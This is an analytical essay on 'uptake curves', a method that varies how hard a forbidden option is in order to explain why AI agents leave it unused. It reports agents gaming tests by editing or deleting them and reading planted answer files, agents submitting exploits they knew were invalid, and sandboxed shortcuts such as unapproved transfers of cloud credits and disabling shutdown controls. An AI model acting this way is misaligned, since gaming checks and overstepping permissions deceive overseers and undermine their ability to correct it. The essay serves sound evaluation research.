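# Varying how hard an extreme option is to see why AI agents leave it unused

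## What an uptake curve is and what it is meant to separate

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task on its own, running commands, reading files and calling other software until it judges the task finished. Most tasks can be done in more than one way. The permitted route is the way the instructions allow. Often there is also an extreme option, an aggressive or forbidden strategy that would serve the task as well or better. An uptake curve plots how often an agent takes the extreme option against how hard that option is. It is meant to help explain why an agent leaves the option unused.

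Suppose a coding agent has to fix a bug that makes one of a developer's tests fail. Tests are short programs that run the code and check its answers. The agent can repair the program, or it can change the answer the test expects, so that the test passes but the bug remains. Agents do cheat this way in practice. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), a set of coding tasks for catching such cheating, mentions a developer whose assistant "just casually deleted my test file".

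If the agent leaves the file alone, it may be behaving well, having seen the file and held back even though it could have changed it in one step. But it may also have been unable to edit the file, because the developer made it read-only and the agent knew no way around that. It may have been able to make the edit but found it too much work, for example because the expected answer appears in forty places. Or it may never have opened the folder with the tests, in which case it didn't turn anything down.

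The reason an agent leaves the file unedited matters because only restraint gives much reason to expect the same conduct from a more capable agent in the same position. An agent that cannot edit the file may start once it becomes more skilled, one that finds the edit too laborious may start once someone gives it a faster tool, and one that never looked may look next time.

A single rate is not enough to tell these explanations apart. If the agent edits the test file in 0 of 100 runs, all four fit. Borrowing a rate from another test of cheating doesn't help much either. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) ran the same four models on two such tests, ImpossibleBench and EvilGenie. The models cheated on 78 to 100% of the tasks in ImpossibleBench but on at most 2% in EvilGenie, so the EvilGenie results alone would have made them look well behaved.

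An experimenter can sometimes rule out one explanation for why an agent leaves an option unused. In *Low Reasoning Effort Is Enough for Routine Office Work by Language-Model Agents* (2026), a study of GPT-5.6 on office tasks, the agent never used a forbidden tool in 840 runs. In 30 of those runs, while the blocked item was still open, the agent received a message that using the tool would count towards its target. Ignorance can't explain why it left the tool unused in those 30 runs, but they don't show how large a gain it would have passed up.

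### Difficulty as a dose

Pharmacologists test a drug by giving groups of patients different doses, keeping everything else the same, and plotting the response against the dose. An uptake curve uses this dose-response design with difficulty in place of the dose. The experimenter holds the task, the gain and the instructions fixed, changes only how hard the extreme option is, and records at each difficulty level the share of runs in which the agent takes it.

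For the test file, the experimenter might put the expected answer in one file, then in four, then sixteen, then sixty-four, and write it differently in each so that a single search-and-replace can't change every copy. The bug stays the same, so the permitted route takes the same effort at every level. The value of a passing test and the exact wording of the instruction not to touch the tests also stay the same.

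Making the edit harder without changing anything else is difficult. Making the file read-only, for example, adds work but also hints that the file's owner wants no edits. If uptake then drops, the cause could be either the extra work or the clearer prohibition. Spreading the answer over more files adds work without adding a warning.

On the standard reading of the curve, a steep fall in uptake suggests incapacity or effort cost, while low uptake even when the option is trivially easy suggests restraint. Effort cost is whatever makes extra steps count against an option for an agent that could complete them. If an agent gets fifty runs per level, it might edit the tests in 45 of them when one file needs changing, in 30 when four do, in 5 when sixteen do, and in none when sixty-four do. This agent was plainly willing, so either inability or effort cost stopped it at the harder levels. A different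 agent might edit the tests in 0 or 1 of fifty runs at every level, including the level where changing one number would be enough. A competent coding agent can change one number with hardly any work, so neither inability nor effort cost readily explains the low uptake.

The inference to restraint depends almost entirely on the easy end of the curve, and it holds there only if the experimenter has made sure that the agent knows the option exists and has some use for it. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026), models played runs of ten word games with an answer file hidden in the file system, and those that cheated often played several games before they found it. Zero uptake in the first game would therefore have been no evidence of restraint. If the bug takes one line to fix, even an agent with no scruples has little use for the option and may fix the bug without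 ever thinking about the tests.

### Trying, succeeding and being inclined to

The steep fall can come from an agent that can't do the edit or from one that won't bother. Counting attempts and completions separately helps distinguish the two. The attempt rate is the share of runs in which the agent starts on the extreme option, whether or not it succeeds. The completion rate is the share in which it finishes. An agent that changes nine of the sixteen files and then gives up adds only to the attempt rate. If attempts hold steady from level to level while completions collapse, the agent is reaching the limits of its ability. If attempts also fall, the cause is less clear, because the agent may think the work isn't worth it or may expect to fail.

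Some published rates count completions and others are closer to counting attempts, which is one reason to compare them carefully. The tests in ImpossibleBench contradict the written specification, so no program that follows the specification can pass, and Zhong and colleagues use the share of tasks passed as the cheating rate. This is a completion rate, because an agent that tries to cheat and fails counts as honest. For their own benchmark, Roth and colleagues put a folder with the reference solution and the tests in the agent's workspace and logged every read or write of those files. Their rate is closer to an attempt rate, because a read counts even if the agent gains nothing from it.

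*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) records separately whether the agent completed the task, whether it took a shortcut, and whether it tried the official path and succeeded on it. In one run with the official path blocked, GPT-5.5 reported a budget shortfall and left the task unfinished, although an unauthorised transfer would have closed the gap. A plain success score would have counted that run as a failure.

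All this depends on the distinction between capability, what a system can do, and propensity, what it tends to do. European Union regulation now makes this distinction too. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI models, lists the two separately as sources of risk and describes propensities as "inclinations or tendencies". It lists the ability to evade human oversight as a capability and power-seeking as a propensity.

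One way to measure propensity is to make the harmful option require almost no capability. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gives the agent a safe tool and a harmful tool and tells it that both achieve the same result. The safe tool then keeps returning errors, and the experimenters check whether the agent switches to the harmful one. Since either tool takes a single call, skill hardly affects the choice. On an uptake curve, this is one point at the easy end, measured under various kinds of pressure.

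Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, also prefer easy tasks, arguing that many propensity tests confuse propensity with capability when the situations vary in difficulty. This seems to be a problem for uptake curves, which vary difficulty on purpose. But the confusion is most harmful when difficulty varies unrecorded and the experimenter averages across all the situations. An uptake curve partly addresses the problem by keeping a separate rate for each level of difficulty. A fall in uptake still mixes propensity with capability, though, unless someone also measures how often the agent succeeds at each level when it tries.

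### Maximizers and satisficers

A maximizer takes whichever available option scores highest by its goal, while a satisficer takes the first option it finds that is good enough. The economist Herbert Simon coined the word "satisficer" in the 1950s for people who lack the time or information to find the best choice. A maximizer whose only goal is passing tests will compare repairing the program with editing the test, and will edit the test whenever that takes less effort or is more likely to work. A satisficer that has already found a workable repair will stop without making that comparison.

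Which of the two a trained agent resembles matters to the debate about AI risk because it affects how much reassurance people can take from good behaviour today. Those who are worried argue that money, computing power and freedom from shutdown help with almost any goal, so an agent that takes whatever scores highest will pursue them as soon as it can, and holds back now only because it is too weak. Formal work on the question tends to assume such an agent. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, calls maximizing expected utility (the average value of an option's outcomes, weighted by their chances) the standard assumption about rational agents in this literature. Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, note that developers typically train agents by reward maximization and describe how this can produce unwanted goals.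 Thorstad (2026), a sceptic, replies in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that an agent need not pursue everything that would be useful to it. He writes that money would serve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

The dispute does not match the distinction between maximizers and satisficers exactly, however. Training an agent with rewards does not guarantee that it maximizes anything, and Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, one of the leading statements of the case for worry, sets out to avoid relying on models of utility maximization. A satisficer will rob the bank if robbery is the first adequate plan it finds, while a maximizer whose goal gives enough weight to honesty won't. An uptake curve therefore cannot sort agents into maximizers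 and satisficers. It bears only on whether an agent starts taking the extreme option once that option becomes easy to see. A maximizer with no competing values would do so, whereas Thorstad would not rob the bank even if offered an unlocked vault.

### What "difficulty" can mean

The horizontal axis of the curve needs a unit, and "difficulty" can mean the number of steps, the skill each step takes, or the total resources used.

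The number of steps can grow while each step stays simple. The Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, takes at least 7 moves with three disks and 1,023 with ten, but each move still takes one disk from one peg to another. Roth and colleagues set the difficulty of one of their games by the number of disks. A single step can also require more skill. For example, a test file might need just one edit but carry a cryptographic signature that the agent would have to forge. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues measure this kind of difficulty on the same scale as ability, so a system whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds about half the time. An option can also require more resources, as when a command that anyone could type may take six hours to run. Roth and colleagues sorted the terminal tasks in their study by the average time models took to solve them.

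An experimenter should add steps or running time to test whether an agent avoids an option because of the effort it takes, and raise the skill required to test whether the agent is unable to use it. However, adding steps may end up measuring inability too, because each step is another chance to fail. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, with independent errors, completes a hundred steps without error only about 37% of the time. *OmniaBench* (2026), a benchmark for general-purpose agents, identifies other sources of difficulty. It lists eight "difficulty factors", including ambiguous requirements and inconsistent information, separately from the abilities a task requires.

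An uptake curve needs a scale for how hard the extreme option is, but the number of disks and the solving times both measure how hard the task itself is. Adding disks makes the permitted route longer and leaves the answer file exactly as easy to read, so one would expect uptake to rise as the task gets harder.

The extreme options in most AI tests so far are forbidden shortcuts in a task, such as reading a planted solution, exploiting a bug in a game's code, or writing a program that recognises the test and returns the expected result. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) covers such shortcuts for agents that use tools, on single tasks and on chains of them. The shortcuts that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues offer are closer to the behaviour that worries people about power-seeking. They include moving another team's cloud credits without approval and disabling the controls that would shut a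 machine down, all inside a sandbox and at low stakes. Sehwag and colleagues use tools described as more dangerous, in cybersecurity and biosecurity for instance, but the tools are simulated. None of these experimenters tested a strategy for taking over anything larger than the task environment. Thorstad separates the claim that agents will pursue power from the much stronger claim that they will pursue it to the point of disempowering humanity, and an uptake curve for answer files is little evidence for the stronger claim.

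## What each explanation predicts for the shape of the curve

Incapacity, effort cost and restraint predict different uptake curves, and a short formula is enough to show how the curves differ and where two of them look alike. Let d be the number of steps the extreme option takes beyond one trivial action, so that at d = 0 the agent only has to change a single number in a test file it has already opened. The share of runs in which the agent carries the option through is then

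U(d) = λ · σ(g − r − k·d) · p^d

The expression in brackets measures how strongly the agent favours the extreme option over the permitted route. The gain, g, is how much better the extreme option would serve the task if it took no extra steps and the agent had no qualms about it. Priced restraint, r, is a finite reluctance, subtracted from the gain. The effort cost, k, is subtracted once for every step. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), turns the resulting balance into a probability. A balance of zero gives 50%, 3 gives 95% and −3 gives 5%. The balance is therefore in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the chance that something happens and the chance that it does not. With σ, the agent usually but not always takes the better option, which suits language models because the same prompt can lead to different actions in different runs.

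Two more factors, p^d and λ, multiply this probability. The first is the chance that the agent gets all d steps right, where p is its chance of getting one step right. The second is the share of runs in which no categorical veto applies. In the vetoed runs, the agent doesn't use the option however large g is.

The table uses a gain of 3 throughout. Any parameter that a row doesn't mention is set to have no effect (r = 0, k = 0, p = 1, λ = 1). The values are invented to show the shapes of the curves.

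| Explanation | Values | d = 0 | d = 2 | d = 4 | d = 6 | d = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incapacity | p = 0.6 | 95% | 34% | 12% | 4% | 2% |
| Effort cost | k = 1 | 95% | 73% | 27% | 5% | 1% |
| Categorical restraint | λ = 0.02 | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Priced restraint | r = 5, k = 1 | 12% | 2% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.005% |

At four steps, for example, the incapable agent still tries the option in 95% of runs but completes all four steps in only 13% of those attempts, so it succeeds in 12% of runs. The agent with an effort cost would succeed every time it tried, but its balance has dropped to 3 − 4 = −1, so it takes the option in only 27% of runs.

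### Attempts and completions

Incapacity and effort cost both predict that completed uptake will fall from 95% to almost nothing as the option gets harder. The incapacity curve drops immediately, while the effort-cost curve stays nearly flat at first. That flat stretch is only weak evidence for effort cost, because an incapable agent that mostly fails late in a task would produce one too. Once uptake is low, both curves fall by a constant factor per step. For example, an effort cost of 1 multiplies uptake by about 0.37 with each further step, as would a success rate of 37% per step.

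Attempt rates distinguish the two explanations much better. The attempt rate follows the same formula without p^d, so the incapable agent tries the option in 95% of runs at every level. The effort-averse agent tries it in 95% of runs at the easiest level and 1% at eight steps, and it finishes whatever it starts.

This works only if the incapable agent doesn't expect to fail. If it does, and counts the gain only in proportion to its chance of success, the balance becomes g·p^d − r − k·d. With a success rate of 0.6 per step and a modest effort cost of 0.5, its attempt rates are 95, 52, 17, 5 and 2%, which closely resembles the effort-cost row. An agent with the same effort cost that didn't expect to fail would start in 73% of runs at four steps instead of 17%. The difference comes from expecting to fail, which can't be identified from the attempt rate alone. The expectation can also be wrong.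 *Lost in Context* describes reasoning models that fail problems within their ability because of premature self-doubt.

The factor p^d is also doubtful, because it assumes that every step carries the same risk. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Toby Ord, 2025) argued for a constant risk. If a long task is a series of steps, each of which could end the attempt, success should decay exponentially with length. Ord changed his mind in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), accepting an analysis by Gus Hamilton in which the risk of failure falls as the task proceeds, for every model Hamilton examined. The difference is large for long options. If the agent in the table gets its first step right 60% of the time and its risk then declines at about the rate Hamilton estimated, it gets through eight steps 17% of the time, compared with under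 2% if the risk stays constant.

Even the decline is uncertain. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that success rates on tasks of different lengths can't establish it, because an average over easy and hard tasks, each with a constant risk, can decline in the same way. Zhao then tested whether a step is as easy inside a long task as inside a short one, which matters more for uptake curves. Each task was a chain of small sums, where each step multiplies the last result by one number and adds another. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, worked through 100 such chains eight times each at 24 steps and eight times each at 48. The first 24 steps were the same in both versions.

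The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in only 573 of 800 (72%) when the task continued to 48 steps. If the risk per step were constant, the model would have completed all 48 steps in about 76% of runs, a higher share than was still correct at step 24.

In a follow-up experiment, Zhao traced most of the loss to the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. The extra steps themselves accounted for little of it, though on a second model, asking for more steps also did some harm. The obvious way to vary the difficulty of the test-file edit is to spread the expected answer over more files, but this also gives the agent more to read, and so may lower p while raising d. It would be safer to put sixty-four files in the workspace at every difficulty level and change only how many of them contain the answer.

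### Low uptake at the easy end

Restraint can also produce a falling curve. In the table, the agent with priced restraint takes the trivial option in 12% of runs and the two-step option in 2%. Since r and k·d are subtracted from the same total, a reluctance of 5 has exactly the same effect as five extra steps, and the agent's curve is the effort-cost curve moved five steps to the left. So a fall in uptake is no evidence that restraint is absent. The easiest level also has to be very easy, because if it takes five steps, an agent with no restraint will show the same 12%.

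When extra steps don't make the option less attractive to the agent, reluctance that a large enough gain can outweigh also produces a flat curve. With a reluctance of 7 and a gain of 3, uptake is about 2% at every difficulty d, so varying d cannot distinguish this agent from one with a veto that lapses in one run out of fifty. The experimenter has to change the gain g instead. At g = 10, the agent with a reluctance of 7 takes the option in 95% of runs, while the agent with the veto still takes it in 2%.

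Whether a restraint is categorical or gives way to a large enough gain matters most when an agent moves from a test to real work, where more may depend on the result. An agent that won't edit a test file to make one test pass might do it to save a week's work. No experiment can establish that a restraint is categorical. If uptake stays at 2% up to a gain of 10, it may stay there at any gain, or it may rise at a gain of 20. The experiment gives only a lower bound on the gain needed to change the agent's behavior, and that bound can be no higher than the largest gain tested.

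An unnoticed or useless option produces the same flat, low curve. If the agent notices the option in only 2% of runs, uptake can't exceed 2% at any level. A one-line bug might put g at −4, where even an agent with no scruples would edit the test in only about 2% of runs.

A control condition deals with both. The experimenter runs the same task with the option allowed, describing it in the same words in both conditions so that the permission doesn't also draw attention to it. If uptake rises from 2% to 95% when the agent may edit the tests, the agent knew about the edit and had a use for it. If uptake stays at 2%, the original curve was no evidence about restraint.

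### Satisficers at the easy end

The formula describes an agent that compares the two routes, which a satisficer doesn't do. If a satisficer starts with whatever looks like the least work, it will try changing the number in the test before it reads through the program to find the bug. Once the test passes, it stops, because that result is good enough. At the easy end of the curve, where the exploit can be the easiest way to get an adequate result, a satisficer may therefore use it as often as a maximizer with no competing values.

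Making the exploit harder doesn't distinguish a satisficer from a maximizer either. Suppose the honest repair takes five steps. A satisficer that looks for the least work will edit the test when that takes fewer than five steps and repair the program when editing takes more. A maximizer that counts effort will switch at the same point if both routes lead to the same result.

A satisficer and a maximizer behave differently only when the exploit offers more than the task requires. In a task with a pass mark of 80 points, for example, honest work might earn 85 and a somewhat more laborious exploit 100. The satisficer has no reason to go beyond 85, while the maximizer will take the exploit if it values the 15 extra points more than it minds the extra steps. An experimenter can therefore hold the difficulty fixed and raise the exploit's score to 200 and then to 1,000. Uptake should rise if the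 agent is a maximizer and stay the same if it is a satisficer.

*BAITBENCH* (2026) tested seven leading agents on machine-learning tasks with optional planted shortcuts that inflate the score. The judges counted 57.1% of the runs as reward hacking, meaning that the agent raised its score without doing the task as intended. A prompt stressing validity lowered that by only 6.2 percentage points, and agents often submitted exploits they had recognised as invalid, so ignorance of the rules explains little of the hacking. But the high rate alone doesn't show which explanation is right, because the same shortcuts could attract an agent that wants the highest possible score and one that wants an acceptable score quickly.

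A satisficer can also be mistaken for a restrained agent. If it comes across the permitted route first, it will stop there, and its uptake of the extreme option will be low at every difficulty level. An experimenter can test for this by varying the order in which the agent discovers its options. If the agent's behaviour changes when the instructions mention the test files before the program instead of after it, the agent is probably not weighing all its options against each other, since the order should not affect a maximizer that knows every option.

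### What makes steps costly to a language model

People avoid extra steps because work is tiring and takes time they would rather spend on something else. A language model has no obvious counterpart to tiredness or lost time, and effort may hardly deter it. If developers reward an agent in training only for the right final result, an extra step doesn't reduce its reward and may increase it.

Agents use steps freely. In *CARE-PO*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) examined 221 runs by two sizes of the model Qwen3.5 on GAIA, a benchmark of long tasks that need tools such as web search. They judged that 68% of the tool calls could be removed without breaking the chain of evidence behind the answer. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) similarly reports that agents on a high effort setting used far more tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), even on tasks they also solved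 on lower settings. Eight extra steps would hardly deter such an agent. If its attempts still fall steeply as difficulty rises, it is more likely to be expecting failure than saving effort.

Some developers now train a cost in, and their penalties don't all have the simple form k·d:

- Ye and colleagues set a reference budget of tool calls for each task before training and price calls against it. One call uses up a third of a budget of three but a tenth of a budget of ten, so the same eight steps weigh less in a bigger task.
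- The penalty in *FrogNano* (2026), on training a small coding agent, grows with the logarithm of the number of tokens beyond a free allowance. Going from two to four times the allowance costs as much as going from four to eight times, so each further step matters less.
- In *Synthesize and Reward* (2026), a task that needs four tool calls comes with a budget of six, and the penalty starts only with the seventh. One would expect uptake to stay level up to the budget and fall after it.

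Penalties like these apply to the whole run, so they also make the permitted route less attractive. If the honest repair takes three steps and the two routes are otherwise equally good, the exploit's only gain is avoiding those three steps, so g = 3k. With k = 1, this is the effort-cost row of the table. With k = 2, uptake becomes almost 100% at d = 0, 88% at two steps, 12% at four and 0.2% at six. The curve is steeper around the point where both routes take three steps. A higher effort cost thus discourages exploits that are longer than the honest repair and encourages shorter ones. The reward that Ye and colleagues use always ranks a successful run above a failed one, however many calls the failed run saved, and the penalty in FrogNano applies only to successful runs. That is sensible design, but it means that an agent learns to look for short successes, including exploits that the grader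 doesn't catch.

Penalties can also have side effects that would make an uptake curve misleading. In *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (2026), a model trained with a penalty on reasoning tokens alone learned to close its reasoning early, a strategy the paper calls "lazy". Ye and colleagues tried a conventional efficiency reward for comparison, and it pushed their largest model towards making no tool calls at all. An agent that made no tool calls would never edit a test file, so its curve would stay at zero for reasons unrelated to restraint.

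Effort can also be a setting that the user chooses for each request. *Effort*, a page of Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, says the setting covers every token the model produces, and that lower effort means fewer and terser tool calls. The setting seems to control k, so an experimenter could test for effort cost by measuring the same uptake curve at two settings and looking for the turn described above.

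Changing the effort setting also affects other things. Anthropic warns of some loss of capability at lower effort, which would lower p, and notes that its small model Haiku 5.5 is more likely at the lowest setting to skip a search or a check, or to stop early. According to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, effort also determines how many files the model reads and how far it continues with a task before checking in with the user. An agent that reads fewer files may never see the extreme option, and one that checks in sooner may get an answer that changes its task. A drop in uptake at low effort could therefore have several causes, but a rise in uptake of a very short exploit would be harder to explain without effort cost.

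Unlike a penalty for each step, a limit on the total should leave uptake of an exploit mostly unchanged until the exploit no longer fits within the limit, at which point uptake should drop sharply. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) includes a prompt with such a limit, in which the agent is given a fixed number of tokens, told that everything it writes counts, and shown how many remain after each step.

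Agents may also act on limits that nobody has set. An Anthropic post on building long-running applications describes "context anxiety", in which models finish early as they approach what they treat as the limit on how much text they can handle. This would look like an aversion to effort that appears only late in a run, and it would affect a long permitted route as much as a long exploit.

Clock time seems to be the least dependable way to make steps demanding. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), agents negotiating with each other coped well with a limit on the number of turns but badly with a deadline in seconds that they heard about only once. A countdown at every turn helped them close more deals, and a reminder to hurry that gave no numbers helped even more. An experimenter who wants an extreme option to feel demanding should therefore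 measure the effort it takes in turns or tokens, or keep reminding the agent of the time.

### Item response curves

Designers of school and psychological tests have long faced a similar problem, because a score depends on both the person and the questions. Their standard tool, item response theory, gives each person an ability θ and each question a difficulty b on the same scale. In the common two-parameter logistic version, the chance of a right answer is σ(a(θ − b)), where the discrimination a sets how sharply the chance drops as difficulty passes ability.

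With θ = 3, a = 1 and b as the number of steps, this curve gives success chances of 95, 73, 27, 5 and 1% at 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 steps. These match the effort-cost row of the table to the last digit because g − r − k·d is the same expression as a(θ − b), with k in place of a and (g − r)/k in place of θ. If an agent could do every step but is unwilling to make the effort, an analyst who fits the standard ability curve to its completions will get a perfect fit and an "ability" of three steps. The quality of the fit therefore can't distinguish inability from unwillingness.

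Some versions of the curve have an upper limit below 1, to allow for able people who make mistakes on questions that are easy for them. In the uptake formula, λ is that limit. Suppose a veto applies in half of the runs, perhaps because the agent reads the instruction strictly in some runs and loosely in others. With the effort penalty from the table, uptake falls from 48% to 37%, 13%, 2% and 0.3% as the option gets harder. If the restraint is instead a penalty of 3 weighed against the gain, uptake starts at a similar 50% but falls faster. As before, a larger gain distinguishes the two, because uptake at the easy end keeps rising towards 100% with the penalty but never exceeds 50% with the veto.

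In all these curves more ability is never a disadvantage. Propensities aren't like that, since an agent can be too cautious for a task as well as too reckless. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore give each question a lower limit b_l and an upper limit b_u, and multiply two logistic curves:

P = A · σ(a(θ − b_l)) · σ(a(b_u − θ))

Here θ is the strength of the propensity and P is the chance of success, which is high between the limits and falls on both sides. The constant A raises the peak to 1. The parameter *a* is set larger when the limits are close together, so that the chance at either limit stays near one half. If one limit goes to infinity, the formula reduces to the ordinary ability curve.

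In their example of what the limits mean, an agent that likes red has to pick the pot with more money in it. When the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice. When the blue pot holds $200, the agent can like red a good deal and still choose correctly. As with priced restraint, the experimenter can find the price of the liking for red by raising the amount in the blue pot until the agent switches. If the agent never switched, whatever the amount, its liking for red would be the counterpart of a veto.

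The researchers gave each of their deliberately easy questions three options. One appeals to agents that lean one way, another to agents that lean the other way, and the third is a poor choice for either, which catches agents that answer at random. They then instructed twelve language models to lean to varying degrees, from −3 to +3, on four propensities: preference for red or blue, risk aversion, introversion, and the habit of giving opinions on things one knows nothing about. For most combinations of model and propensity, the correlation between the instructed and measured strength was 0.9 or more. The exceptions included a Nemotron model that hardly responded to instructions about introversion, with a correlation of 0.12.

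That shows the scale registers a leaning when there is one, though a leaning that comes from an instruction may not behave like one that comes from training. A harder test was whether the measurements help predict which questions a model will get right, and they helped a little. Adding propensities to 18 measures of the abilities each question demands typically raised the prediction score by 0.02 to 0.03, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. On six existing benchmarks not designed around propensities, the gain was 0.019 when the predictor was tested on a benchmark it had not seen in training, and there was almost no gain otherwise.

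Romero-Alvarado and colleagues distinguish questions that require an exactly neutral agent from questions where the propensity makes no difference. Both kinds have a propensity range centered on zero, but the range is narrow for the first kind and wide for the second. To check whether the width matters, they gave their predictor only the midpoints, and it did worse in all six comparisons on their main benchmark. The distinction applies directly to flat uptake curves. When the extreme option is useless, the propensity makes no difference, because scrupulous and unscrupulous agents alike leave the option unused. Averaging such tasks with informative ones makes every agent look more restrained than it is.

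*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to 28 propensities, including need for power, conscientiousness and conformity, with 8,376 generated questions. But its scale is coarse. A language model that judged each question without seeing the intended limits matched both limits exactly for 30.5% of the questions and came within one level on both for 83.2%. The battery also doesn't include reluctance to break a rule as such, and conscientiousness and conformity are probably the nearest substitutes.

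The one-sided curve is enough to describe the uptake of an extreme option, because more willingness to break the rule always means more uptake. The two-sided curve is useful when the experimenter scores something else, such as whether the agent finishes the task by the permitted route. The agent can then fail either by editing the test because it has too little restraint or by refusing to touch any file in the project because it has too much.

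## Experiments that raise the price of an option for animals and people

Decades before there were AI agents to test, psychologists made rewards harder to get, usually by requiring more lever presses, and recorded how much an animal still took. Pressing a lever breaks no rule, so these experiments can distinguish inability from unwillingness to make the effort, but they don't show how restraint affects behaviour. The nearest evidence on restraint comes from people who had a chance to lie or steal.

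### Progressive ratios and the break point

On a progressive-ratio schedule, each reward requires more lever presses than the one before. Hodos (1961), in *Progressive ratio as a measure of reward strength*, trained four rats on a schedule that added the same number of presses each time, and varied the concentration and volume of the reward. The measure is the number of presses in the last run the rat completes, now usually called the break point. For example, if the requirement rises by five presses each time and a rat completes the run of 60 but gives up during the run of 65, its break point is 60. Hodos found that the break point was related to the reward and to how deprived the rat was.

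Experimenters have to decide when a rat has given up. In a follow-up by Hodos and Kalman, the session ended after 15 minutes without a press. In the abstract, which the Behaviorist Book Club's *ABA Fundamentals* reprints, they acknowledge that this limit is arbitrary. A shorter limit would lower the break point recorded for any rat that takes long rests.

Researchers also disagree about what the break point measures. Hodos's title calls it reward strength. Salamone, Correa and colleagues (2018), in *Dopamine, Effort-Based Choice, and Behavioral Economics*, object that the break point also drops when the experimenter mounts the lever higher, which makes each press harder without changing the reward. Olartez Sanchez (2015) notes that it changes with the size of the step from one run to the next. The available alternatives also affect it. Salamone and colleagues trained eight rats to press for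 a food they liked, then put free lab chow in the chamber. The rats pressed much less, although the food they were pressing for had not changed. Salamone and colleagues conclude that the break point shows how much work an animal will do for a reward, which depends on the work and the alternatives as well as the reward.

Fatigue is a further problem, because the number of presses required only goes up, so the rat always meets the hardest levels last, when it has pressed and eaten the most. It may stop at 65 presses because 65 is too many, or because it has already made several hundred. An experimenter can avoid this by setting the levels in random order. With an AI agent, starting a fresh run for each difficulty level is enough, as long as the option doesn't get harder within a run.

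The break point also leaves out most of the curve. Every completed run earns exactly one reward, so two rats that both stop at 60 have earned the same number of rewards, even if one would have taken far more than the other if every reward had required 5 responses. To measure that difference, the experimenter has to hold each response requirement fixed long enough to count how many rewards the animal takes.

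### Demand curves

A demand curve plots total consumption, usually per day, against price. Hursh and Roma (2015), in *Behavioral Economics and the Analysis of Consumption and Choice*, describe an experiment in which rhesus monkeys worked for food or for water sweetened with saccharin while the price rose from 10 responses to 372. The monkeys had no other food, but they did have other water. Their food consumption fell slowly, and over much of the range they worked harder as the price went up. Saccharin consumption fell steeply, and the work they put into getting it generally fell too. Economists call the first kind of demand inelastic and the second elastic. Demand for petrol in the United States was also inelastic during the 1970s, when the price tripled and consumption fell by only 10%.

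Hursh and Silberberg proposed an equation for such curves in 2008:

log Q = log Q₀ + k·(e^(−α·Q₀·C) − 1)

Here Q is the amount consumed at price C, and Q₀ is the amount consumed at price zero. The constant α sets how quickly consumption falls as the price rises, and the constant k sets how far it can fall. If the logarithms are to base 10, k is measured in powers of ten, so with k = 2 the curve levels off at a hundredth of Q₀. (This k is unrelated to the effort cost in the uptake formula.) The product Q₀·C is the number of presses the animal would need to get as much as it would take for free.

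Suppose a rat would take 100 food pellets a day or 200 sips of a sweet drink if getting them took no work. Let α be 0.00002 for the pellets and 0.0001 for the sips, with k = 2 for both. These numbers are invented, but they give curves much like the monkeys'.

| Price in presses | Pellets taken | Presses for pellets | Sips taken | Presses for sips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| 10 | 91 | about 910 | 87 | about 870 |
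| 50 | 65 | about 3,230 | 11 | about 540 |
| 100 | 43 | about 4,340 | 4 | about 370 |

At a price of 50, for example, α·Q₀·C for the sips is 0.0001 × 200 × 50 = 1. The bracketed term is e^(−1) − 1 = −0.63, and multiplying it by k = 2 gives −1.26. Consumption is therefore 200 × 10^(−1.26), or about 11 sips. For the pellets, α·Q₀·C is only 0.1, and the same steps give about 65 pellets.

An experimenter who offered the food and drink for free would conclude that the rat wants the drink twice as much as the food. But at a price of 50, the rat takes six pellets for every sip. The same reversal could happen with AI agents. When editing a test file takes a single step, one agent might do it in 90% of runs and another in only 50%, yet only the second might still do it when it takes sixteen steps. A ranking of agents at one difficulty level therefore may not hold at another.

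The sips' curve is steeper for two reasons. Their α is five times as large, and their Q₀ is twice as large, so getting the full free amount takes twice as many presses. The equation separates these two effects, as its designers intended. In a 1988 experiment, two groups of rats earned their daily food at 1 to 360 presses per delivery. One group got one pellet per delivery and the other got two. The groups' demand curves had different starting points and slopes, but Hursh and Roma report that a single α fitted both.

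Hursh and Roma report the same pattern for monkeys that pressed for injections of three anaesthetic drugs, each at two or three doses. Changing the dose changed how many injections the monkeys took at a low price, but α differed only between drugs. Hursh and Roma convert α into an "essential value", which is higher when demand falls less as the price rises, and get 252 for ketamine, 212 for phencyclidine and 51 for dizocilpine. This order matches how fast the drugs act, with effects peaking after 1, 10 and 32 minutes respectively. Potency doesn't explain it, since ketamine was the weakest of the three. However, the prediction that α stays constant across reward sizes has failed in some experiments, including some on hens.

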